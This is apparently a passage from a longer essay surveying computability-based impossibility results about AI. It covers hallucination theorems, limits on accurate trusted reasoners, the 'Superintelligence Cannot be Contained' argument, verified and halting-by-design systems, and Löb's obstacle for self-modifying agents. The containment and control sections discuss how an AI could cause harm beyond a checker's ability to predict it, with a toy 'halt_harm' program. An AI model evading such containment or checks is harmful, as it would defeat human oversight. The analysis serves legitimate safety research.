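Model 3 gets question 1 right, but it is wrong on question 3 and every later question. In general, model n is wrong on question n and every later question, so every model makes infinitely many errors. A program can compute the correct answers by generating the list and running the models.

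The running time of every current language model grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A program can list all programs with time limits of this kind, so there is a single f that none of them computes correctly. The proof also works for any individual model, treated as a list of length one. Xu and colleagues conclude that no architecture, training data or prompt can eliminate hallucination, and that a model cannot eliminate its own by checking its work.

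As with the halting theorem, the hard case depends on the system. Since f is computable, some program that is not on the list computes it and never hallucinates in that formal world.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, before arguing that it matters little. They allow each question a set of acceptable answers instead of a single correct one, and show that under some assignment of acceptable answers, every possible language model fails on infinitely many questions. Such an assignment exists because all possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. No program can answer every question acceptably under this assignment, because it would then be a language model that never hallucinates, which the result rules out.

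### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues argue that their conclusion applies to real language models because the formal world is part of the real world. This argument is weak because the proof defines the correct answer to "Is a shark a fish or a mammal?" as a string chosen because certain models did not output it. If they all answered "fish", "fish" would be wrong. The theorem shows that every model errs in some possible world, but not how often it errs in ours.

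Whether a given program halts is a matter of fact, but Turing's 1936 theorem implies that any system that always answers "yes" or "no" to such questions will sometimes be wrong. A language model that has to answer everything will therefore make some errors. According to Suzuki and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Banerjee and others used this argument to conclude that we must "live with" hallucinations.

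Xu and colleagues remark that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before answering one. But their formal definition counts every output other than f(s) as a hallucination, including "I don't know". If refusals do not count as hallucinations, their argument shows only that any answer a model gives to a question outside its training data is wrong in some formal world, and the same is true of any answer a person gives without having been told it.

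Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models without external aids cannot safely make safety-critical decisions on their own. They call this a direct corollary, but it doesn't follow, because the theorem does not show that any errors fall within a particular task. A task such as checking a dose against a table may contain no hard cases. They also note that poor training data can cause errors on computationally easy tasks, which is a better reason for caution.

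They say that the theorem does not apply to models with external knowledge, because such models learn about f from sources other than training examples. This is true if the source is a person or a database that can supply f's answers, because the combined system then changes along with f. But adding a calculator or code interpreter does not avoid the theorem, because the model and the tool together are still one program, and the same construction works against the pair.

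### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question k with probability 1/2ᵏ. A system that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but users get a wrong answer to fewer than one in a million of the questions they ask, on average. The theorem about infinitely many errors is therefore compatible with any error rate above zero.

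Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training method can bring the error rate below any chosen target, with any chosen level of confidence, if it has enough training examples. The method works for any assignment of acceptable answers, including uncomputable ones, and for any probabilities with which users ask questions. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the questions users later ask, and all the training answers must be acceptable.

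The proof uses rote memorisation. The system stores each training question with its answer, repeats the answer when the question comes up again, and returns an empty string for anything new. This works because the questions missing from a large enough sample together make up only a small share of the questions asked.

The method needs too much data to be practical. The number of examples in the proof grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings using only the English alphabet and a space. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method, but they prove that no other method needs much less data in the worst case without assumptions about the questions and answers. They suggest that designers look for assumptions that suit natural language.

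They conclude that the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from the diagonal argument. This is a correct reply to Xu and colleagues, but it does not show that anyone can achieve a low error rate with a realistic amount of data, because engineers cannot build a memoriser with 10²⁸ examples any more than they can build AIXI.

Whether a tiny probability of error is acceptable depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues point to data compression, where engineers follow Claude Shannon in ignoring very unlikely sequences. This reasoning assumes that the questions come from a fixed distribution. An attacker who has a copy of the system can look for inputs on which it fails and send only those, so a low average error rate on ordinary questions gives little protection.

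Undecidable questions can also have correct answers. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. A system that must answer "true" or "false" will have difficulty, but one allowed other answers can correctly reply that those axioms do not settle the question.

### Why language models guess

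The hallucinations that people complain about rarely involve undecidable problems. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A birthday is one of 366 possibilities, and a lookup table could contain the right one, so no diagonal argument explains this error.

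Their explanation is statistical. A base model, meaning one that has only learned to imitate a large body of text, assigns a probability to every plausible statement. We can use those probabilities to sort true statements from false ones, by accepting a statement if its probability is above a certain threshold. Suppose that we test this on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half of it randomly chosen errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

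error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated at the threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, because each person has one right date and hundreds of wrong ones, and they argue that δ is small after this kind of training. If the sorting goes wrong 10% of the time, the model should therefore produce errors about 20% of the time or more. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can sort the true ones from the false without having seen them.

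Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already studied arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They warned that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and the later paper explains why. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but training a model to imitate text does not produce one like this, because its answers are very unlike the training text.

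Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, because they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination will outweigh the tests that reward guessing.

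This fits Turing's remark about infallible machines. His theorem implies that a designer must accept either some wrong answers or some missing ones. Kalai and colleagues describe incentives that push towards wrong answers even where no theorem requires them.

At least one impossibility theorem about hallucination does not derive from the work of Gödel or Turing. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats a model's answer as a combination of reports from its internal parts. When the parts compete over a fact they share, no way of combining their reports can at once be truthful, add no unsupported confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer. In the current version, Karpowicz calls the comparison with Gödel a "historical analogy" and states that his results do not follow from Gödel's. The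 results also don't show that any answer is false. In his worked example, a toy model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", yet he still calculates that there is unsupported confidence.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, start from a system that is free to abstain. For each instance of a task it either gives an answer or outputs "don't know", and it may use random numbers. They define three properties:

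- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. A system that uses random numbers must have no chance at all of giving one.
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate. Their grounds may be a proof, a record of tests or a mixture, and the assumption may be mistaken.
- The system reasons at human level if, for every instance that a person can solve with a proof, it has some chance of giving the solution.

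Their theorem is that no system has all three properties. The main task they consider is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Let A be a system for this task, and assume for now that A always finishes and uses no random numbers. Panigrahy and Sharan construct this program, written here in the notation used for `contrary`:

```
def goedel_program():
    if A(goedel_program) == "well-behaved":
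        while True:
            pass        # loop for ever
    else:
        return 0        # stop at once
```

If A says `goedel_program` is well-behaved, the program loops forever, so A is wrong. If A says it is not well-behaved, it stops, so A is wrong. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know", after which the program stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved. They have solved an instance that A cannot solve, so A does not reason at human level.

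The full proof also covers systems that use random numbers or that sometimes never finish. The program can no longer safely run A itself, so it takes as input a pair (P, T), where P is a program and T is supposed to be a complete, finite record of A examining P. If T is not a valid record or does not end with the verdict "well-behaved", the program stops. Otherwise it runs P on (P, T) and returns the result with the word "Not" in front.

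If A is accurate, this program stops on every input, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P stops on every input. But A cannot report this about the program. If it did, there would be a record of that run. Given its own text and that record, the program would run itself on the same input, and so on without end. A's report would then be false, which contradicts the assumption that A is accurate.

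Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, as Rice did for Turing's theorem. Their extension requires that A always finishes and that running A inside a program does not by itself give that program the property.

### Planning and time limits

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal, and a program that computes the state each move leads to. Solving it means finding a series of moves that reaches the goal or proving that none exists. Any question about whether a computation halts can be written as a planning problem. Its states are those the computation passes through, each move carries out one step, and the goal is a state in which the computation has stopped.

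Panigrahy and Sharan apply this to a version of `contrary` that stops only if A outputs that the program never will, so an accurate A cannot report that the program runs forever. In the planning version, A must output "don't know", although anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that no plan exists.

They also give a version in which a plan does exist, for systems that always finish. The example tests planning less than it seems to, because a program that uses no random numbers has only one possible next step, so every state in the problem has a single useful move. A simple planner that keeps making that move will reach the goal.

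Panigrahy and Sharan's time-bounded theorem is more surprising because it concerns a decidable problem. The problem is whether a given program stops on a given input within T steps, which anyone can settle by running the program for T steps. They consider a program that passes its own text and the limit T to A. If A answers "does not halt within the limit", the program stops. Otherwise, it loops forever.

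Suppose that A is accurate. The program stops only if A answers that it will not stop within T steps. Any such answer is true, so the program does not stop within T steps. The length of this proof does not depend on T. Apart from running A, the program needs only a fixed number of steps, c. If A answered "it will not stop within T steps" after fewer than T − c steps, the program would stop before step T, and A would be wrong. So A has to output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps.

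If T is 10¹⁸, a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about 32 years to run T steps. An accurate system with an hour to answer must abstain, although somebody who trusts it can give the correct answer immediately. Panigrahy and Sharan restate the result for graphs, networks of points joined by links. In one graph with about T points, a short proof shows that no path leads from one particular point to another, but an accurate, trusted system needs almost T steps to report this.

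This version applies even to finite problems, where A and its users still differ in the time they need. It therefore blocks a reply that works against most theorems of this kind, that real questions are finite and a computer can settle them by brute force.

### Calibrated answers

A weaker requirement is that the system give sensible probabilities rather than perfectly accurate answers. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system A calibrated if, whenever A has probability p of answering "halts" for a program, the program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". A may still abstain.

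They construct a program that estimates p by running A on the program's own text many times, with A drawing fresh random numbers on each run. If p appears to be above one half, the program loops forever, and if p appears to be below one half, it stops. The estimate is right at least 99% of the time unless p is exactly one half. That leaves these cases:

| A's chance p of answering "halts" | The program's chance of halting | Within 0.25 of p? |
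|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | No |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | The rule does not apply |

If the system A is calibrated, it can therefore never answer "halts", and the program then halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A abstains every time. Their proof does not quite show this, because their definition would still let A answer "does not halt" on up to a quarter of its runs. But A still never gives the right answer, which is enough for the comparison with people.

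The theorem uses a much stricter standard of calibration than forecasters do. We normally call weather forecasts calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, which is an average over many days. Panigrahy and Sharan require the probability to be roughly right for every program, including one that someone designed to contradict the forecast. A system can be well calibrated in the ordinary sense and still be badly wrong about that program.

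### Whether the proof separates people from machines

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from Lucas and Penrose's claim that minds surpass all machines. They claim only that an accurate, trusted system fails on some instances that people can solve, but their proof relies very little on anything specific to humans.

Suppose a second program, B, takes as an axiom that A is accurate. B can use the same short argument to conclude that `goedel_program` is well-behaved. It can also immediately answer the question with the limit of 10¹⁸ steps. So the gap is between a system and whoever assumes that the system is accurate, and a machine can assume this as easily as a person can. B also has a corresponding program that it cannot judge, but a third system that assumes B is accurate can judge it.

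A can itself prove that if A is accurate, then `goedel_program` is well-behaved, just as a formal system can prove that its Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. People who trust A can conclude that the program is well-behaved only because they also assume that A is accurate. If A made the same assumption and gave that conclusion as its answer, `goedel_program` would loop forever and the assumption would be false. A has to leave the question unanswered because the program's behavior depends only on A's answer.

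The same thing can happen to a person. Suppose Ruth answers questions about programs by email, always replies within a week, and never makes a false claim. Someone writes a program that emails its own text to Ruth, loops forever if she replies "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. Ruth has to reply "don't know", but colleagues who trust her can prove the program stops. By the definition Panigrahy and Sharan use, Ruth does not reason at human level. This suggests that no reliable and trusted reasoner, human or otherwise, meets the definition.

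The role of trust is odd in another way. A cannot certify its own program whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust only gives other people a proof that they might otherwise lack. An accurate system could therefore qualify as a human-level reasoner while everybody doubted it, and stop qualifying once people came to trust it, without any change in the system. (For the simple `goedel_program`, trust isn't even necessary. Anybody can run the program, wait for A to output "don't know", and see that it stops.)

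Panigrahy and Sharan defend their definition with a comparison to chess. If a supposedly human-level system could not solve positions that most chess players could, we would doubt that it had reached human level. That seems fair for chess, where such a failure would suggest that the system lacked some general skill. But the winner of a chess position does not depend on what the engine announces about it. Failing on `goedel_program` shows only that A cannot truthfully announce something that its own announcement would make false.

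### Whether the conditions hold in use

The theorem requires people to assume that a system never errs on any instance of a task. Language models sometimes invent facts such as birthdays, so nobody should assume this of them. People trust such systems to be right often enough for a given purpose. That isn't enough for the proof, because a system that is right 99.9% of the time might be wrong about `goedel_program`.

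Some narrower systems come close to the theorem's conditions. One example would be an AI system that calls a program well-behaved only if it has found a proof that the checker Lean accepts. Many mathematicians would trust its positive verdicts almost completely. The theorem then applies, and the system has to leave the question about the program built from its own code unanswered. Its users lose very little, because they can run that program or work out the answer themselves.

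Someone also has to ask the troublesome question. Programs that call AI systems are now common, and people often ask AI systems about programs, so a system may well have to judge a program that calls it. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that such calls may not be implausible once systems have general abilities. But a call alone causes no difficulty. If a program uses a model to summarise documents, whether the program stops does not normally depend on the model's output about that program. A server that keeps running for as long as a checker approves it is closer to the troublesome case, but the checker would have to approve it specifically for being certain to stop. This must be very rare outside deliberate attacks and logic papers.

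Designers could train a new version of the system to recognise the old `goedel_program` and answer correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan reply, as Lucas did about machines that add axioms, that the new version has a `goedel_program` of its own. But each failure is narrow, because every such question must refer to one exact version of the system, and the next version can answer it.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern worst cases, and that a system with these limits could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They also accept that looser definitions of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning might be compatible with one another and useful in many applications. AGI needs only a looser definition of this kind. An AGI can leave its own `goedel_program` unanswered, as Ruth has to leave hers.

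## Whether undecidability rules out proving an AI safe

An AGI loses little by leaving the question about its own `goedel_program` open. It would matter much more if nobody could establish whether an AI system will hurt people, and several authors have argued from computability theory that nobody can. Whether a program ever causes harm depends on what it does, and some programs cause harm while others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can therefore decide for every program whether it causes harm.

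### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, gave a detailed version of this argument. They treat a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the result. To contain it, a controller must block R whenever running it on D would harm people, and allow it otherwise. The controller therefore needs a function `harm(R, D)` that always returns an answer, and always the right one. To show that no such function exists, they describe a program built like the one in the proof of Rice's theorem, with a harmful act in place of the addition:

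```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run(T, I)         # any program T on any input I, in isolation
    harm_humans()     # stands for any harmful act
```

Running T on I harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. `halt_harm` therefore causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so evaluating `harm(halt_harm, (T, I))` would solve the halting problem.

"Containment" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the controller must allow every harmless run. A controller that blocks everything keeps people safe but does not meet this definition. The theorem also concerns prediction, which some controllers don't need. A controller could run `halt_harm` and cut the power if it reached the call to `harm_humans`, without knowing beforehand whether it would. This works only if the controller can recognise the harmful step when it comes, which may be difficult with a real AI.

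### Four claims about checkers and AI

In Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, the theorem becomes a proof that nobody can design a perfect containment strategy. That runs together several claims, of which the theorem supports only some. If a "checker" is a program that always answers and is always right about harm, the claims are:

- No checker works for all programs.
- No checker works for all AI programs.
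- Nobody can verify this particular AI.
- Nobody can build an AI and prove it safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will cause harm. The same reasoning applies to AI programs alone, if "AI" is defined broadly enough. A harmless AI that runs indefinitely can be changed so that after each reply it also runs one more step of a program T on an input I, and does something harmful if T ever finishes. The new program is as intelligent as the old one at least until then, and it causes harm exactly when T halts on I. A checker that worked for all such AIs would therefore solve the halting problem. The proof has to start from a harmless AI, because if every AI were harmful, a checker that always answered "harmful" would be right.

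Undecidability doesn't imply that nobody can verify a particular AI. Alfonseca and colleagues try to get closer to that conclusion by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, similarly claim to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. A system that can run every program does raise some undecidable question, such as which inputs make it run forever, but that need not be the question we care about. For example, if a web page runs whatever program a visitor types and displays the result as text, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the page will finish. We can still establish that the page never deletes a visitor's files, as long as it has no way to do so.

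A program can be safe even though a particular formal system cannot prove it. Suppose a program searches the theorems of a system F for a contradiction and does harm only if it finds one. If F is consistent, the program is harmless, but by Gödel's second theorem F cannot prove this. A stronger system can, and an engineer who wanted a safe program would delete the search.

Alfonseca and colleagues also point to busy beavers, the Turing machines that leave the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, for a given number of states. In 2021 nobody had managed to analyse about 40 of the machines with only five states, and they argued that a superintelligence with vastly more states must be harder to judge. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state machines, with a proof verified by the software Coq. Tiny programs can be hard to analyse, but these were the hardest machines of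 their size, and a long program can be easy to analyse if it is written to be.

The theorem does not settle whether anyone can build a general AI and prove it safe. It shows that every possible checker fails on some program, but engineers need only one checker that can prove one such AI safe.

### Checkers that may refuse

Engineers choose which programs to run, so they can use a checker that labels each program "certified" or "not certified" and run only the certified ones. Like a cautious halting tester, such a checker can be right every time it certifies a program, but it must also reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice we must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all of those errors can be rejections of harmless programs.

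Developers can also supply a proof with their program, an approach called proof-carrying code. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it is routine, and the checker can be small.

Here is a program that anyone can verify by hand:

```
def clip(x):
    if x < 0:
        return 0
    if x > 1:
        return 1
    return x
```

For every number x, the program returns a result between 0 and 1. It returns 0 if x is below 0 and 1 if x is above 1. Otherwise x is already between 0 and 1, and the last line returns it unchanged. These three cases cover infinitely many inputs, and Rice's theorem does not rule out the proof, because the proof is about one program.

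The proof assumes that x is a number, so it doesn't cover the special value "not a number", which computer arithmetic produces from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Both comparisons are false for this value, so `clip` would return it unchanged.

If we pass a neural network's output through `clip`, the result will lie between 0 and 1 as long as the network always finishes and produces a number, even if nobody understands how the network works. Haider defines complete control as requiring us to predict an AI's actions fully, but here we can guarantee a limit on the system's output without predicting it.

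Much larger proofs exist. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the seL4 kernel always does what its specification requires. A kernel is the core program of an operating system, and it decides which other programs may use the computer's memory and devices. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of the programming language C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years and some 200,000 lines. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling, but object that a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language, one that can express every algorithm. C is just as general for practical purposes. Programmers can use it to write programs that nobody can analyse, but they can also use it to write programs that can be proved correct, as the seL4 team did.

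seL4 shows that Rice's theorem does not prevent verification of useful software. Verifying an AGI would be much harder, though, because seL4 has no learned parts and its designers planned it with the proof in mind.

### Machines built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can avoid the problem of undecidability by how they design an AI. They assume we already have a judge, a function that takes an input and an AI's output and returns True if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for an arbitrary AI whether the judge would accept all its outputs. But developers can start from a few components proven to produce only outputs the judge accepts, and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. This yields infinitely many AIs that don't need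 to be checked afterwards.

An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, we could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ of them and show each result to the judge. The problem is therefore decidable, but checking every input is infeasible even for black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, of which there are about 10²³⁶. Melo and colleagues prefer a filter, which runs the judge on each output and replaces any that the judge rejects with an acceptable default reply.

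Loops cause trouble for this scheme. An AI agent repeatedly feeds a model's output back into the model, and if the process never ends, there may be no final output for the judge to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter. They compare this limit with mortality in living things. They would like there to be few enough possible final states, perhaps 32, for experts to study each one.

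They write that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This is true only if the inputs are also limited. Consider a program that reads a whole number n, runs T on I for n steps, and does harm if T has halted by then. It halts on every input, but it is harmless on all of them only if T never halts on I. So no algorithm can decide the safety of every program that always halts. Fixing the input length, as in their neural network example, removes this problem.

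Melo and colleagues also propose subtracting from the AI's reward a penalty that grows exponentially with time, which they say would mathematically guarantee that it eventually stops. A system that actually maximises the reduced reward would have a reason to stop. But they want to establish whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers specified, so the proposal assumes part of the answer. A counter that switches the system off does not depend on the system's goals.

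### What the restrictions cost

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricted programs would be useless for a superintelligence, because we would want it to work on problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. A time limit alone would barely reduce what a machine could do. One that had to stop after a century could still match people, whose careers are shorter. But the limit would hardly make the machine easier to verify, because nobody could check everything it might do in a century. Proofs become practical when programs are small, have a simple structure or can produce only a narrow range of outputs. These restrictions may well make programs less general, though no theorem establishes by how much.

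Even feed-forward networks can be hard to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal's proof that deciding whether such a network has a given alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This too is a worst-case result, and developers may be able to train networks that are easier to check.

The other difficulty is defining harm. In `halt_harm`, the harmful step is a labeled instruction. Real AI systems produce text or signals to motors, and whether these hurt anyone depends on what happens next. An engineer could use code like `clip` to prove that a drug pump never exceeds a certain dose, but the limit might be wrong for a particular patient, or the pump might deliver too little. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. This difficulty would remain even if the halting problem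 were solvable, because someone would still have to specify what a perfect checker should count as harm.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite machines

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI cannot be both fully general and certifiably safe. He tries to rebut the design-based reply from Melo and colleagues with a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a network of computers and their connections. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure.

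The proof turns computations into structures:

1. For any Turing machine M, write a sentence that describes a complete run of M. The objects stand for moments and tape squares, and the relations record what is on each square at each moment, where the machine is and which state it is in.
2. The sentence requires that the run start correctly, follow M's instructions and reach a halt. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when M halts.
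3. So the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts.
4. An algorithm that listed all such truths would therefore reveal every machine that never halts. We can already find every machine that halts by running them all side by side, so the two searches together would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that we can check any one finite system by exhaustive search. But he argues that an AGI may rewrite itself, so a guarantee has to cover every finite configuration it might become, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for that.

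The theorem covers structures of unlimited size, but a computer with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many configurations. Rewriting its own program doesn't add any configurations, because the program is stored in the same memory. The argument does apply to a system that can acquire new hardware without limit. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every safety property, and some properties are easy to prove. For example, if each computer in a row copies the setting of the one on its left, and the first is off, a one-line proof shows that all of them are off, however long the row is.

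Gumbau Mezquita sums up the case of fixed systems as a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound (it never certifies an unsafe system), complete (it certifies every safe one) and fast all at once. A verifier that may refuse to certify some safe systems gives up completeness, so the result does not rule out designing a system that such a verifier can certify.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

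The same preprint also considers a modifier, a procedure Φ that turns each program x into its next version Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. His proof applies Rice's theorem and makes these assumptions:

- The behaviour of Φ(x) depends only on the behaviour of x, and not on how its author wrote it.
- A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and Φ leaves it unsafe.
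- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Counting a silent program as unsafe is odd if safety means never causing harm, but the proof also works without that assumption, provided that Φ preserves the safety status of some programs and changes that of others. The assumption that Φ makes some safe program unsafe matters more. Designers could use a modifier that installs a new version only with a valid proof that it is safe, and otherwise keeps the old one. If the proofs are reliable, this modifier never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem does not apply. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the modifier avoids his result, with some loss of self-improvement.

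His own example refutes his further inference that no algorithm can tell whether a program *known* to be safe will still be safe after its next change. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the modified program Φ(x) answers input 0 as x does but never answers any other input. Every modified program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "it will become unsafe" is right about every program known to be safe. The undecidable question is whether x was safe before the change. His inference does hold for some other modifiers, such as one whose modified program runs the old program on input 0 and does harm if that run ends.

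A system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour keeps changing. For example, if `clip` is applied to every output of a network that never stops learning, the outputs will always stay between 0 and 1. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have such a certificate.

His argument about testing is stronger. For any finite set of tests, some program passes all of them and misbehaves on other inputs. But he then assumes that any verifier that halts has checked only finitely many inputs. A proof works from the program's text, so it can cover every input, which is why three cases were enough for `clip`. This oversight also weakens his argument that any adequate supervisor of an AGI must itself be an AGI, which would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A small, fixed proof checker can check a proof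 found by a much more capable system.

### Broader claims of impossibility

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further than any of these theorems by claiming to show that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He considers only what he regards as the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for it would also cover easier cases. But a proof that control is impossible in the worst case would not extend to easier ones. Yampolskiy accepts that we can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves the cases in between for later work.

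He also quotes an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Rice's theorem cannot support such a claim, because it shows only that no checker can judge every design correctly.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of results of this kind and record which ones have proofs. They list the containment theorem as proven, as a consequence of Rice's theorem, and the claim that advanced AI is unexplainable as unproven. For Yampolskiy's claim about control, they note a less than rigorous proof "under degenerate conditions". It relies on paradoxical orders that no system can obey, like Haider's example "Disobey this order". A machine that ignores such orders is no more dangerous for doing so. Brcic and Yampolskiy also observe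 that the same proof would show that people cannot control other people, or even themselves.

The survey concludes that nobody can ever prove an AI completely safe, though probabilistic guarantees remain possible, because deductive systems have limits and we do not know the axioms of the physical world. The limits of deduction do not support so general a conclusion, since they allow proofs about particular programs. Our ignorance of the physical world does support it, but that reason does not depend on Gödel's or Turing's results and applies to bridges as much as to AI. The original seL4 proof, for example, assumes that the processor works as its manufacturer describes, which no proof about the program can establish.

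## Whether a reasoning system can trust its own successors

An AI can avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by installing a new version of itself only when it has a proof that the version is safe. But a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes it very hard for the AI to approve a new version that also acts on proofs and uses the same axioms.

### Löb's theorem

Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply, and write □P for the statement "F proves P". People who trust F think that whatever it proves is true, so they accept □P → P for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, F itself proves □P → P only if it proves P.

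For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless it proves the conjecture itself. Most mathematicians would accept that statement without thinking about prime numbers.

The proof uses three facts, which hold because F can reproduce the routine work of checking a proof:

- If F proves A, then F proves □A.
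- F proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- F proves □A → □□A.

By Gödel's method we can construct a sentence L that F proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L is "if F proves this sentence, then P". Suppose that F proves □P → P. Then:

1. F proves L → (□L → P), by the construction of L. Using the facts about □, it also proves □L → (□□L → □P).
2. F proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □P.
3. F proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
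4. This is equivalent to L, so F proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From □L and □L → P, F proves P.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the false statement 0 = 1. The statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 then means that F does not prove 0 = 1, that is, that F is consistent. If F proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent F does not prove its own consistency.

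The derivation works for anything that obeys the same three rules, including knowledge and belief as logicians usually describe them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences like L, and proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency. The same kind of contradiction undermined Penrose's argument, which assumed that a mathematician knows her own reasoning to be sound.

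### An agent that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose that an agent runs a chemical plant and adjusts a valve only after proving in F that the adjustment is safe. It has designed a faster successor that will follow the same rule. Before switching the successor on, the agent tries to prove that everything the successor does will be safe:

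1. The successor's code shows that if it makes an adjustment a, then F proves that a is safe.
2. If F proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
3. So if the successor makes an adjustment a, then a is safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the code, but Löb's theorem blocks step 2. F proves step 2 for a particular adjustment only if it proves outright that the adjustment is safe. The agent could check every adjustment the successor might make, but this would mean doing all the successor's work in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a method that works even when the agent cannot predict what its successor will do, a requirement they called the Vingean principle.

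Adding step 2 as an axiom makes things worse. Let F* be F plus the axiom "any adjustment that F* proves safe is safe". By Löb's theorem, F* then proves that every adjustment is safe, including one that bursts a tank.

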